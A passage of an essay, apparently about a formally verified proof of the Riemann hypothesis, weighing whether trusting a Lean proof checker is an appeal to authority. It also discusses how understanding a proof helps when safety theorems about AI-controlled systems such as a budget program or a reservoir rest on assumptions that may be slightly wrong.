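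People may also come to understand a proof after its correctness is settled. By 1 December, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had explained the core of the Riemann argument in 15 steps, and other people had posted expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of those two expositions, and no independent mathematician had reviewed them in full, according to Root.cz. An earlier case is encouraging. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

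### The objection from authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, believes theorems that Lean has checked, but he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step. Lean does the sceptic's job mechanically. Friedman thinks something gets lost, because a person who tries to refute a claim ends up understanding it, and a certificate from Lean doesn't give anyone that understanding. In an example he takes from the mathematician David Bessis, a person tries to picture a straight line that crosses a circle in three places, fails, and by failing comes to see why two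 is the limit.

He is right that most people's confidence in the Riemann proof rests on authority. They have read, perhaps only in a newspaper, that Sutherland ran nanoda, and they haven't run it themselves. The same would be true of a proof about an AI system, and the people relying on it would include ministers and judges who have never heard of a kernel.

Still, a proof checker is an unusual authority. Kumar needed only a file to show that Lean was wrong, and nobody had to take his word for it or consider his reputation, whereas showing that an eminent mathematician is wrong may take another eminent mathematician and several months. An AI company's assurance that its model is safe can't be tested like this. If the choice is between trusting the company and trusting a checker that strangers constantly try to break, the checker is the better authority.

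### When only the truth is needed

A mathematician who wants to learn why a theorem is true gets little from a 17-million-line file. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules, which are sensible for a prize, require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk.

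A gatekeeper such as the office's budget program can refuse a payment without anyone having to understand the induction behind it. If a theorem has the right statement and its bridging assumptions hold, an ugly proof supports a safety claim as well as a beautiful one. Anthropic takes a similar view of mathematics. It doesn't want formal proofs to replace readable ones, but thinks formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with what AI produces.

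Understanding the proof can still help with those two conditions. In the office's refund version, the proof works without using the sign of the amounts. Somebody who followed the proof, rather than seeing only the word "accepted", might notice this and ask what a negative payment does to the money. Software can do part of this job by listing the assumptions a proof never uses.

Understanding a proof also helps when an assumption turns out to be slightly wrong. The reservoir's calculated risk of 0.0019 over three hours depends on a 0.01 chance of an overflow from the High level with the gate open. If the true chance is 0.011, the theorem no longer applies, and an operator who has only the theorem has no guarantee. Anyone who has followed the calculation can see that the risk is proportional to that chance, so it rises by a tenth, to 0.0021, and stays well within the limit of 0.005.

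The operator could get the same reassurance without understanding the proof, by asking the AI for a more general theorem that gives the risk for every value of that number. Now that proofs take so little effort to produce, this is often the better option. But the operator has to know which number to ask about. That's obvious in a theorem with three numbers, but when a theorem has thousands of assumptions about a power grid, people who can't follow the proof may not know which of them the result is most sensitive to, and would have to ask about them all.
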